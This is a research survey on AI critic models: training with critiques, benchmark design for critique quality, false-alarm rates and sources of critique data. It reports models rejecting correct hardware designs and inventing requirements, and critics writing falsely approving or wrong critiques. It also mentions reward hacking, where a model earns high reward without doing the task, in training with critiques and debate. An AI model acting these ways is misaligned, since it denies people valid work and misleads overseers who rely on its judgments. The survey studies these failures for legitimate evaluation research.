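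Self-distillation worked much less well when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence that gave only whether the answer was correct. This shows that the content of the critiques mattered, but not whether the explanations or the solutions contributed more. The baselines didn't include training the small model directly on the larger one's solutions, which would have been a useful comparison.

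### How much a critique can teach

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and less if one result is rare. The untrained generator solved 3.4 percent of the mazes, so each reward carried about 0.2 bits on average. If every maze were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail about three quarters of the time, giving GRPO no training signal. A preference between two answers also carries at most one bit, and it doesn't show whether either answer is good. A critique can also identify a move the generator overlooked.

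However, much of the information in a critique concerns its wording, and some of it may be false. A model that imitates critiques has to learn the wording and any errors along with the useful part. That may be why imitating human critiques made Qwen3-4B a worse judge than it was before training, while one-bit rewards made it better. Ankner and colleagues also found that even good critiques can be unhelpful for training if the model won't have critiques of that quality later.

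Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the verbal feedback they keep, from the full text down to a single preference. Keeping less loses the explanation but makes the data easier to collect in large amounts. They note that no theory yet predicts when the richer feedback is worth the extra work of collecting it.

One comparison in *EnGRICH* suggests that critiques can make up for having fewer labels. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9 percent both when trained on 12,000 pairs with a reward for matching human reasons and when trained on all 60,000 with a reward only for right choices. Gemma did slightly worse with the smaller set (66.6 against 67.4 percent). But the researchers didn't train on the 12,000 pairs without the critiques, so those pairs may have been enough on their own.

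### When a critic's errors become the labels

The systematic errors that distort training with automated checks can also enter through people's labels. Suppose a critic wrongly warns that any function that calls itself will crash. Labelers compare pairs of equally good programs, only one of which contains such a function. If 40 percent of labelers believe the warning and the rest choose at random, 70 percent will prefer the other program. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns this difference in score:

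ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85

Collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in the false difference. If the same number of false alarms were split evenly between the two kinds of program, the preferences would stay at 50 percent and the difference would be zero.

A critic can also change ratings without changing what a reward model learns. If Saunders and colleagues' critic had lowered every summary's rating by the same amount, comparisons between the summaries would not have changed. A critic does harm when it lowers the ratings of some good answers more than others.

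The methods above differ in how well they limit such errors. Ankner and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B to choose the preferred answers, write the critiques and judge the final best-of-16 test. If Llama had a mistaken preference, the reward model could learn it and score higher on the test as a result. The RewardBench results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the same judge.

*EnGRICH* limits the damage by rewarding reasons only when the choice matches the recorded preference. If those preferences are biased, however, the rubric generator can learn key points that justify the bias. According to the paper, the method doesn't eliminate reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well.

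In Song and colleagues' experiments, the critic saw the question and the answer but no reference solution, so its critiques could be wrong. Self distillation has some protection on puzzles and mathematics, because when a false critique leads to a wrong revision, training makes that revision less likely. Story writing has no answer key, so a language model judges the revisions instead. Feedback modeling has no such protection in any task, because the generator learns to predict false critiques as well as true ones. The researchers expect that feedback from real users would need filtering.

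### The missing test of critic-assisted labels

None of these experiments tests whether critic-assisted human labels produce a better model than unassisted ones, a question McAleese and colleagues left open with CriticGPT. A direct test would have one group of people label answers with a critic's help and another label the same answers without it. Researchers would then train a model on each set of labels and compare the two models. No one appears to have published such an experiment, though there is evidence that critics change people's labels and that critiques can improve a trained model.

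The closest experiment uses an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answers questions and another criticises or supports the answers before a language model decides whether they are correct. The paper reports that this reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Bob's reward stopped rising fairly early in training, so the researchers checked whether it could do better. They kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for judging the answers correctly against an answer key. Bob then learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, which suggests the debate had not brought out all of its ability. The experiment can't show whether human labelers would have resisted Bob's false alarms, or whether a generator trained on their labels would have learned to avoid harmless habits that Bob criticised.

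## How benchmarks measure the quality of a critique

There are usually many good ways to criticise a flawed answer, so benchmarks can't mark a critique against a single right one. They instead measure qualities that tend to accompany a good critique, but a bad critique can score well on each of the four common measures. This table uses invented critiques of a function that should average a list of numbers but leaves out the last one.

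| Measure | What earns a high score | A bad critique that could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A person or model likes it better than another critique | A polished review that warns of an integer overflow which can't happen |
| Recovery of a known flaw | It mentions the flaw | A list of twenty complaints, one of them about the last number |
| Correct verdict | It calls the function wrong | "Incorrect, because the function rounds its result" |
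| Improvement of the revised answer | The revised function passes its tests | "This is badly structured, so start again" |

The last critique identifies no flaw, but a capable generator may still get such a simple function right on a second try. CriticGPT's raters answered separate questions about the planted bug, fake problems and overall quality, which helps prevent some of these failures.

### Preferring one critique to another

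In 2023, the developers of Shepherd and Auto-J, two early trained critics, had GPT-4 compare the critics' output with critiques from other models. Such preference judgments are still a common measure for work that has no answer key, such as journal manuscripts. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They concluded that the AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

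An editor can prefer a review without checking its claims, though, and an AI judge may favor AI-written reviews for their style. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. The studies covered different journals and models, and the first compared the points raised while the second compared editors' ratings.

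### From verdicts to revised answers

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that researchers had used critiques to do better on particular tasks without assessing the ability to criticise in general. It proposed a benchmark called CriticBench. A different team used the same name in 2024 for the *CriticBench* that later work mostly cites, which contains about 3,800 answers to mathematical, commonsense, symbolic, coding and algorithmic questions. The critic has to say whether each answer is wrong, and its score combines precision and recall:

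F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Both measures here count whole answers rather than individual complaints, so a program can calculate them. This made it easy to compare many models on 15 sets of questions.

Because 51.63 percent of the answers in the test were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would have a precision of 51.63 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 score of about 68. Of the 15 general models tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ever had a higher F1 score, and GPT-3.5 did so with only one of its three prompts.

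The verdict can also be right when the critique is bad. The team behind *RealCritic* had people rate a sample of critiques on CriticBench:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

In this sample, bad critiques came with the right verdict more often (86 percent) than good ones did (79 percent). Scoring by verdict would therefore pass most of the bad critiques and fail about a fifth of the good ones.

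RealCritic, published in January 2025, scores a critique by whether the corrected answer that follows it is right. It uses five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, all with known answers. It also includes tests in which models criticise their own answers, or criticise and correct an answer over several rounds.

Because the same model writes both the critique and the correction, it can ignore the given solution, solve the problem afresh and get full credit. The researchers adjusted their prompt and added a check to catch this, but a strong solver may still reach the right answer after a poor critique. A comparison of critics is more convincing if one fixed model revises the solutions using each critic's feedback, and also revises them without any critique.

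### Checking a critique against a known flaw

If researchers plant a flaw, they can check directly whether a critique mentions it. *FLAWS* (2025) takes scientific papers and inserts errors that undermine their claims.

Models have scored highly on a similar test in medicine. In an October 2026 preprint on medRxiv, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read papers about clinical trials. The reviewers didn't know that the papers contained planted errors of method, such as faulty randomisation, and found 27 percent of the errors. The 15 language models in the new study found between 53 and 96 percent, with Claude Opus 5.5 finding the most, according to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*

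The models might have read about the 2008 errors during training, so Rust's team made a second set from trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99 percent of these errors. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian report on the preprint, gives 94 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86 percent for GPT-6 Luna.

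The models' lead over people is so large that it is unlikely to be an artefact, but its exact size is uncertain. The figure for people dates from 18 years ago. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged which errors each review had found, and another Anthropic model got the highest score. The two judges used a fixed answer key and didn't know who had written the reviews, which leaves less room for favouritism. The detection rate also doesn't account for any other criticisms in a review.

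Those other complaints are hard to count if the list of known flaws is incomplete, as it was in the tests of code reviewers. The human lists in *EnGRICH* have only three to seven points, and each point can match at most one claim, so a critique with ten true claims cannot reach full precision.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) suggests how much an incomplete answer key can lower a critic's measured precision. It describes a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers. The researchers read 100 of the system's complaints that matched nothing on the key. They judged 40 of them real but more specific than the key, and another 27 plausibly valid. Only 13 were plainly incorrect. If a critic makes ten complaints and four match the key, its measured precision is 40 percent. If two thirds of the other six are also valid, its true precision is 80 percent. The researchers were judging their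 own system and may have been generous, but an incomplete key can only make precision look too low.

### Planting flaws in research designs

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, avoid the need for a complete list by comparing two versions of the same experiment. They start with machine learning papers that leading conferences had selected for talks or spotlights, and build each pair in four steps:

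1. A language model extracts the details of one experiment, including its data, procedure and metrics, and rewrites them as a proposal of about 1,050 words.
2. The model plans one flaw and edits it into a copy of the proposal. The median edit changes only 2 percent of the text.
3. Further model calls check that the edit departs from the paper, that it would change the experiment someone runs, that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper, and that no odd wording gives it away.
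4. The researchers remove pairs that some models find easy, which leaves 1,858.

The most common flaw, in about a fifth of the pairs, is a confounded comparison, in which the edited design changes something else along with the factor under test. The model being tested sees both versions and is asked to pick the sounder one. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

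Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. Fable 5 scored 79.6 percent on the pairs it answered, or 73.5 percent if refusals count as errors. The older Opus 4.6 was right in 66 percent of single comparisons, but it got only 43 percent of pairs right in both orders. When models were right in only one order, it was often the order that put the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

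Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from their reviews that 86 percent of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In many of the rejected pairs, reviewers saw the edited version as a legitimate alternative. Even a perfect judge could not reliably pick the original in these pairs, so the best models, at 78 percent, are less than 22 points below the highest achievable score.

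In another respect the test is too easy, because a critic usually sees one answer without a sound version to compare it with. When models rated each proposal separately from 0 to 100, every model's accuracy fell, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the best, but it rated the original higher in only 68.8 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### The right place for the wrong reason

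Picking the sounder design doesn't show that a model found the flaw in the other one. When a model chose correctly with the designs in one order but not the other, it might just have been picking whichever came first. The researchers therefore had Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasoning from its correct attempt with a description of the planted flaw. The table shows the four possible grades, with invented comments on a design that tunes its settings on the test data, which inflates its reported accuracy.

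| Grade | Comment |
|---|---|
| Exact | "It tunes on the test data, so the reported accuracy will be too high." |
| Same element, different reason | "Tuning on the test data leaves too little data for training." |
| Valid but different flaw | "It runs each method once, so the difference could be chance." |
| Not found | "The other design is easier to follow." |

For the top grade, the reasoning has to identify the part of the design that changed, what it changed to and why that is a flaw. When in doubt between the first two grades, the judge has to choose the lower one.

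| | Cases | Exact | Same element, different reason | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 435 | 92.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 75.7% | 24.3% | 0% |
| All 19 models | 8,781 | 85.5% | 14.4% | 0.1% |

No case received the grade for a valid but different flaw, so a benchmark that scored only whether the model pointed to the right part of the design would have given credit in 99.9 percent of cases, although one explanation in seven was wrong or too vague. For Haiku 4.5, the share was one in four. This matters because a researcher who wrongly believes that the problem is too little training data may collect more and keep tuning on the test data.

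These percentages cover only pairs that a model got right in one order, so they don't measure how often its explanations are right in general. They also depend somewhat on the judge. GPT-5.2 regraded 160 of the cases and mostly agreed with Opus 4.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient.

The same audit shows that a model can explain a flaw correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In 7,507 cases, a model's first explanation of the flaw was exact, but it picked the flawed design when it saw the pair in the other order. In one example, a model wrote that excluding failed cases "raises a red flag", but praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed. Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong choices and found that models often identified the flaw but excused it as standard practice, or treated extra detail as a sign of rigour.

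On 896 of the harder pairs, models made fewer of these errors when they also received three reviewers' written critiques of each design, sorted by severity, even though the prompt didn't mention tampering. Naming the type of flaw also helped a great deal, but in practice nobody knows the type in advance.

On other tasks, models fail mainly at noticing the flaw, which a single combined score would hide. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to a false premise in a request for recommendations. GPT-5.5 detected 59.6 percent of the false premises and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 60.0 percent. When they detected one, they scored 0.92 and 0.89 out of 1, respectively, for locating it.

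### When flaws are rare

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 50 are flawed. It detects 80 percent of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones:

true alarms = 0.8 × 50 = 40

false alarms = 0.1 × 950 = 95

Only 40 of the critic's 135 alarms are right, a precision of about 30 percent. In the next table, the critic is the same and only the number of flawed answers changes.

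| Flawed answers in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A critic cannot raise a false alarm about a sound answer if every answer in the test is flawed. When half are flawed, as in CriticBench, the critic looks precise because it has few chances to raise a false alarm. Tampered ML has a similar limitation. Exactly one design in each pair contains the planted flaw, so a critic is not penalized for finding fault with every design.

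The models that checked Yang and Wang's mechanics solutions and those that reviewed Mahmud's hardware designs look equally good by recall alone, at about 95 percent. But the first group flagged 0.7 percent of sound solutions, while the second rejected 22 percent of correct designs. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 items were flawed, the first group would raise about 48 true alarms and 7 false ones, and the second about 47 true and 209 false. Whether 209 false alarms are acceptable depends on how long each takes to check.

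Some newer benchmarks include sound material. The main part of *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests models on inputs that include images, contains only flawed inputs, but an additional set contains valid ones. Tests with this set showed that models with higher recall can also raise more false alarms, while cautious models are more precise. The valid inputs had to be filtered because the original data sets had labelled some ambiguous or contradictory items as correct. Without filtering, the test would have counted a critic's justified objections to those items as false alarms.

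Adding sound answers to a benchmark only partly corrects its precision figure unless they are about as common there as in real use. Developers can also report recall and the false-alarm rate separately. Anyone who knows roughly how common flaws are in their own work can then estimate the precision to expect.

### Do trained critics still beat general models?

CriticBench tested two 13-billion-parameter models trained specifically to write critiques, Auto-J and UltraCM, which scored 65.3 and 61.1. Both beat GPT-3.5, which scored 59.9 when given worked examples in the prompt, and CriticBench concluded that such training works. This was weak evidence for trained critics even in 2024, because GPT-3.5 scored 69.9 when asked only for a verdict, GPT-4 reached 86.0, and rejecting every answer would have scored 68.

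The better evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from experiments that measure how well a model does after receiving a critique. Polezhaev and colleagues' small critic gave Kimi K3 better advice than Kimi K3 gave itself, and Kim and colleagues' critic improved a generator's writing more than the untrained gpt-oss-120B did. But both critics were trained to improve another model's results and then tested on that same skill, so these experiments don't show that small trained critics find more flaws than large general models.

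The most relevant comparison for finding flaws is OpenAI's, in which a model trained for code review did better than GPT-5 when both had the same tools. This suggests that critic training still helps a frontier model, but it doesn't show that a small specialist model can compete with one. The comparison is also limited to two of OpenAI's own models.

No published test appears to have measured whether a specially trained critic finds more flaws than the general models of late 2026. Tampered ML and RPCBench tested only general models. A test comparing the two would need material that neither critic had trained on, since a specialist can easily look better on the kind of flaw it was trained to find.

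## Where the training data for critique models comes from

A critic mostly learns to find the kinds of flaws it sees in training, so its developers need accurate critiques of typical flaws. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used replies from internet forums as critiques and paid experts to write more. In *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the critiques. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid filmmakers and other video professionals to criticise captions of short videos.

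The table compares these sources with those used to train other critics. Some critics appear twice because their developers combined sources. The Codex reviewer is missing because OpenAI hasn't described its training data.

| Source | What developers know for certain | Cost | Main defect | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's critiques | A person objected to something | High | Often vague, and limited to what people notice | OpenAI's 2022 critic, part of Shepherd, *EnGRICH*, the video critic |
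| Planted flaws | One flaw and where it is | High with contractors, low with models | Can differ from natural mistakes | CriticGPT, SPC |
| Community comments | Readers voted for the comment | Low | Popular comments can be false | Most of Shepherd |
| A stronger model's critiques | Nothing, unless someone checks them | Low | The critic can learn the model's errors | CritiqueLLM, Auto-J, the first step of Critique-out-Loud |
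| Critiques written with test results in view | Whether the answer passes | Low where tests exist | The critic later has to manage without the results | CTRL's first stage |
| Expert scores | How good the answer is | Very high | A score leaves out the reasons | DeepSeekMath-V2, which later used automatic labels too |
| Outcomes of revision | Whether the revised answer succeeds | Many model calls, plus tests or a judge | A false critique can earn the reward | CTRL's second stage, RL4F, Critique-RL (with a reward for verdicts), Polezhaev and colleagues' advisor |

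### Comments from forums and experts

Meta trained Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 8,000 critiques. Most came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 of Reddit's more serious forums, such as r/AskHistorians. Wang and colleagues treated a post as the question, a comment on it as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

Most replies don't criticise anything, so the researchers searched for replies with phrases such as "incorrect" or "beg to differ", and for answers that had been edited by their own author after a reply. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if the reply had a higher vote score than the answer.

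Votes are weak evidence of truth. In one published training example, the answer was that Microsoft had no plans to add a web browser feature to Internet Explorer 8 and had released no plans for later versions. The reply begins "You are obviously wrong" and points out that Internet Explorer 9 should support the feature. That doesn't contradict the answer, so a critic trained on this example learns to object to something the answer never claimed.

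The other 1,317 critiques came from experts, at a quoted price of $8 each. They saw a correct answer next to the model's answer, which made errors easier to find. Adding more of these critiques to the forum data improved Shepherd, according to GPT-4's ratings.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, people preferred Shepherd's critiques about 60 percent of the time over those of SelFee, a model of the same size trained on 178,000 examples from ChatGPT. Shepherd tied with ChatGPT, writing more very helpful critiques but also giving more wrong verdicts. For example, given the answer that frogs eat insects and that some species also eat fruit and nectar, Shepherd wrote that it was "not accurate" and that some frogs eat mainly plants, which is false.

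### Critiques copied from a stronger model

Ke and colleagues thought that critics trained on GPT-4's unaided critiques wrote comments that were too general. They therefore gave GPT-4 a reference answer, which people had checked and corrected where necessary. GPT-4 used the reference to critique other answers, then rewrote its critiques to remove direct comparisons with it while keeping the details.

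GPT-4 also turned critiques of single answers into comparisons of two answers. It did this both before and after hiding the reference answer, and the researchers discarded the 7.7 percent of comparisons where the two orders gave different verdicts. They then trained CritiqueLLM, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 36,000 critiques.

When ChatGPT revised its answers using CritiqueLLM's critiques, the average score rose from 6.39 to 6.53, almost as much as with GPT-4's critiques (6.55). On logic questions, however, the score fell from 5.32 to 5.14 with CritiqueLLM's critiques and to 4.46 with GPT-4's. Ke and colleagues found that CritiqueLLM had written misleading comments about the reasoning.

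The drop on logic questions would be expected if CritiqueLLM had inherited GPT-4's weakness, but it doesn't prove that it did. The averages are consistent with a test of only 22 logic questions, and GPT-4 graded all the revisions. CritiqueLLM's critiques also slightly lowered the mathematics score, while GPT-4's slightly raised it, so a small critic can add mistakes of its own. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) found that factual errors were common in critiques from the open-source critics of the time. Those errors could have been inherited or could be the critics' own.

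Letting the stronger model see the right answer makes its critiques more accurate, but the critic that copies them has to manage without it, as CTRL's critic did without the test results. Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Setting The Table with Intent*, measured the loss on a task where models choose the columns for a table comparing research papers:

| Source of the critique | Score after revision |
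|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o, with the right columns in view | 0.307 |
| GPT-4o, without them | 0.263 |
| Two small models trained on the informed critiques | 0.268 and 0.269 |

Almost all the benefit disappeared when the critics had to work without seeing the right columns, and the small remaining gain was not statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4o could recommend the right columns when it had seen them. But Padmakumar and colleagues also read 25 of the critiques that GPT-4o wrote without seeing those columns. They found that 24 percent were too generic, 20 percent contained factual errors and 20 percent contained mistakes in reasoning, so a small critic trained to copy them would have learned from many flawed examples.

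### Critiques that have to fix the answer

Developers now rely less on training critics to imitate example critiques. For tasks with tests or answer keys, such as code and mathematics, they mostly use examples only to start the training, if at all, and then reward the critic for correct verdicts or successful revisions. People still write critiques for tasks that a program can't check, and Cen and colleagues wanted those critiques to be good enough to correct an answer.

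The researchers first examined two earlier collections, the data from OpenAI's 2022 critics and MM-RLHF, which includes critiques of answers about videos. They used ChatGPT to sort the critiques by whether each explained how to fix the answer, and they checked about 200 from each collection. In OpenAI's data, 47 percent of the critiques of summaries and 49 percent of the critiques of other answers gave no usable fix, compared with 90 percent in MM-RLHF. Critiques without a usable fix include "Describe him more" and "Green description error."

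The test was strict, because a critique passed only if an editor could act on it without seeing the source passage. "The answer should include the response of the African Union" failed, though anyone with the passage could follow it. Many of the failed critiques could still have helped OpenAI's refinement model, which had the passage. Cen and colleagues say that earlier critiques are also often inaccurate or incomplete, but they counted only the missing fixes.

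They blame the vagueness on annotators having to write critiques without using them to correct anything. OpenAI's labelers did often rewrite the summaries as well, but they had the passage in front of them, so their critiques didn't need to contain the correction. In the video project, the critique has to work as an instruction:

1. Annotators label details such as the camera angle, and a model drafts a caption from the labels.
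2. An annotator watches the video and writes what is wrong or missing in the caption and what it should say.
3. The model rewrites the caption using the critique.
4. If the new caption is still wrong, the annotator improves the critique and the model tries again.
5. A second person checks the result. Annotators earn a bonus for work without errors, and reviewers earn one for finding errors.

One draft described an aircraft with a silver structure at its nose, flying from left to right and producing a cloud. According to the critique, the aircraft was flying from right to left, the cloud was already there, and the silver object was trailing behind the tail. The model could then correct all three mistakes.

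About 95 percent of captions were accurate after one critique. Annotators earned $30 for 50 captions, or 60 cents per critique, compared with $8 for Shepherd. The 60 cents excludes bonuses, reviewers' pay, and the project's largest cost, which was the six weeks to three months of paid training that new annotators needed.

The researchers tested which qualities of a critique mattered by having language models damage the critiques in different ways, then training an 8-billion-parameter model on each version. The caption and critique scores measure how many short word sequences match those in the human-approved text. The middle column shows how often the model preferred the corrected caption to the draft; guessing would score 50 percent.

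| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Preferred the corrected caption | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by a second person | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| One error added | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

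False critiques did more damage than vague ones. When every critique contained an error, the captions were about as good as those of a model trained on captions alone, which scored 12.0. The results may exaggerate the damage from leaving out a correction. If a critique made only one point, the researchers replaced it with a statement that the caption was accurate, so the training data included flawed captions labelled as accurate.

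Gemini's low scores are further evidence against copying a stronger model's critiques, but scoring by matching words favours a model that has learned the annotators' style. The second check also made a large difference, so asking for a critique that fixes the caption was not enough.

### Critics that always object

If every answer in the training data is flawed, a critic can imitate the data well by objecting to everything, without learning to recognize a good answer. Cen and colleagues therefore included correct captions, for which the right critique is "The caption is accurate and requires no edits." CTRL's first stage used brief positive feedback in the same way. Including correct answers should help, but Cen and colleagues didn't train a critic without them to measure how much.

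A model's critiques can also be too positive. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a general model called Alpaca wrote positive critiques of nearly every answer. It described one answer as "well structured" even though the answer included the claim that the stock market carries no risk.

Models can object too often even without critic training. In Mahmud's full test of models that review hardware designs, general models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, although the test contained equal numbers of correct and buggy designs. Some models misapplied rules of the hardware language or invented requirements. GPT-4.1 rejected 59 percent of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2 percent.

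Some of the unnecessary rejections came from asking for the verdict before the reasons. In 15 replies, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. For three of the models that rejected too much, putting the reasons first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, even when the models weren't told to reason more carefully. Developers could also put the reasons first in the critiques they train on, at no extra cost.

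### When models plant the flaws

Models can now plant flaws on a large scale. In *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 took 17,000 correct formal translations of mathematical statements and introduced errors from a list of categories, producing 70,000 faulty translations. About 56,000 compiled, and a second model judged that 52,521 of those contained the right type of error.

Such checks confirm that a flaw exists, but not that it resembles flaws that occur in practice. *RXSynth* (2026), on bugs that crash Java programs, likewise argues that a program with a genuine defect can be a poor training example if the set of examples as a whole differs from bugs found in real code.

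Models often plant flaws that are too easy to find. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs written by GPT-4 that included giveaways such as a variable named `unclosedString` or the comment "Here is the bug". The paper's solution was to train a model on pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people. This model worked better when it wrote only the change instead of the whole program.

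Another remedy is to reward the model for planting flaws that lead to wrong answers. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a model corrupts part of its own correct solution and then tries to recover the right answer. As it gets better at recovering, it has to find more effective corruptions. But an effective corruption needn't look like a natural mistake. In the bug-planting game that Choi and colleagues studied, the bugs became less realistic as they got harder.

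When Sonwane and colleagues' agent introduced bugs by accident, its changes added 416 lines on average, compared with 6 in a standard set of real bugs. The accidental bugs were harder than deliberate ones for GPT-5, which repaired 53 percent of the accidental bugs and 68 percent of the deliberate ones, but easier for GPT-4o, which repaired 18.5 and 13.4 percent.

Training on planted errors may not teach a model to recognise natural ones, even when the two closely match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors made by models trained only on correct solutions.

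One model recognised 94 percent of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8 percent of natural ones. Another recognised 83 percent of planted errors in multiplication and 20 percent of natural ones. The planted multiplication errors were not obviously unrealistic. For each of 100 natural errors made by the second model's counterpart, the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors, and in 99 cases these included the exact natural error.

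Wu and colleagues conclude that an error's location matters as well as its form. A rule can put a wrong digit anywhere, but a model goes wrong at steps where the wrong digit seems plausible to it. Another possible explanation is that the natural errors came from near-copies of the models doing the checking, which probably had the same weaknesses. A separate critic might have caught more of these errors, just as SPC's critic caught more natural errors after training on planted ones.

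Scores on planted flaws can be misleading. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested code reviewers and found that a score combining precision and recall fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when only real samples counted. The planted bugs were small and familiar, and they came one at a time. The reviewers also did much worse on large changes, so part of the fall may be due to the size of real changes rather than the kind of bug.

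Developers can still use planted flaws if they choose them carefully. Earlier research cited in *RXSynth* found that a smaller set of synthetic bugs, selected for being close to real ones, could train a model better than a larger, unfiltered set. Developers need real bugs to compare the synthetic ones with, so planting flaws reduces the number of real examples they need but not to zero.
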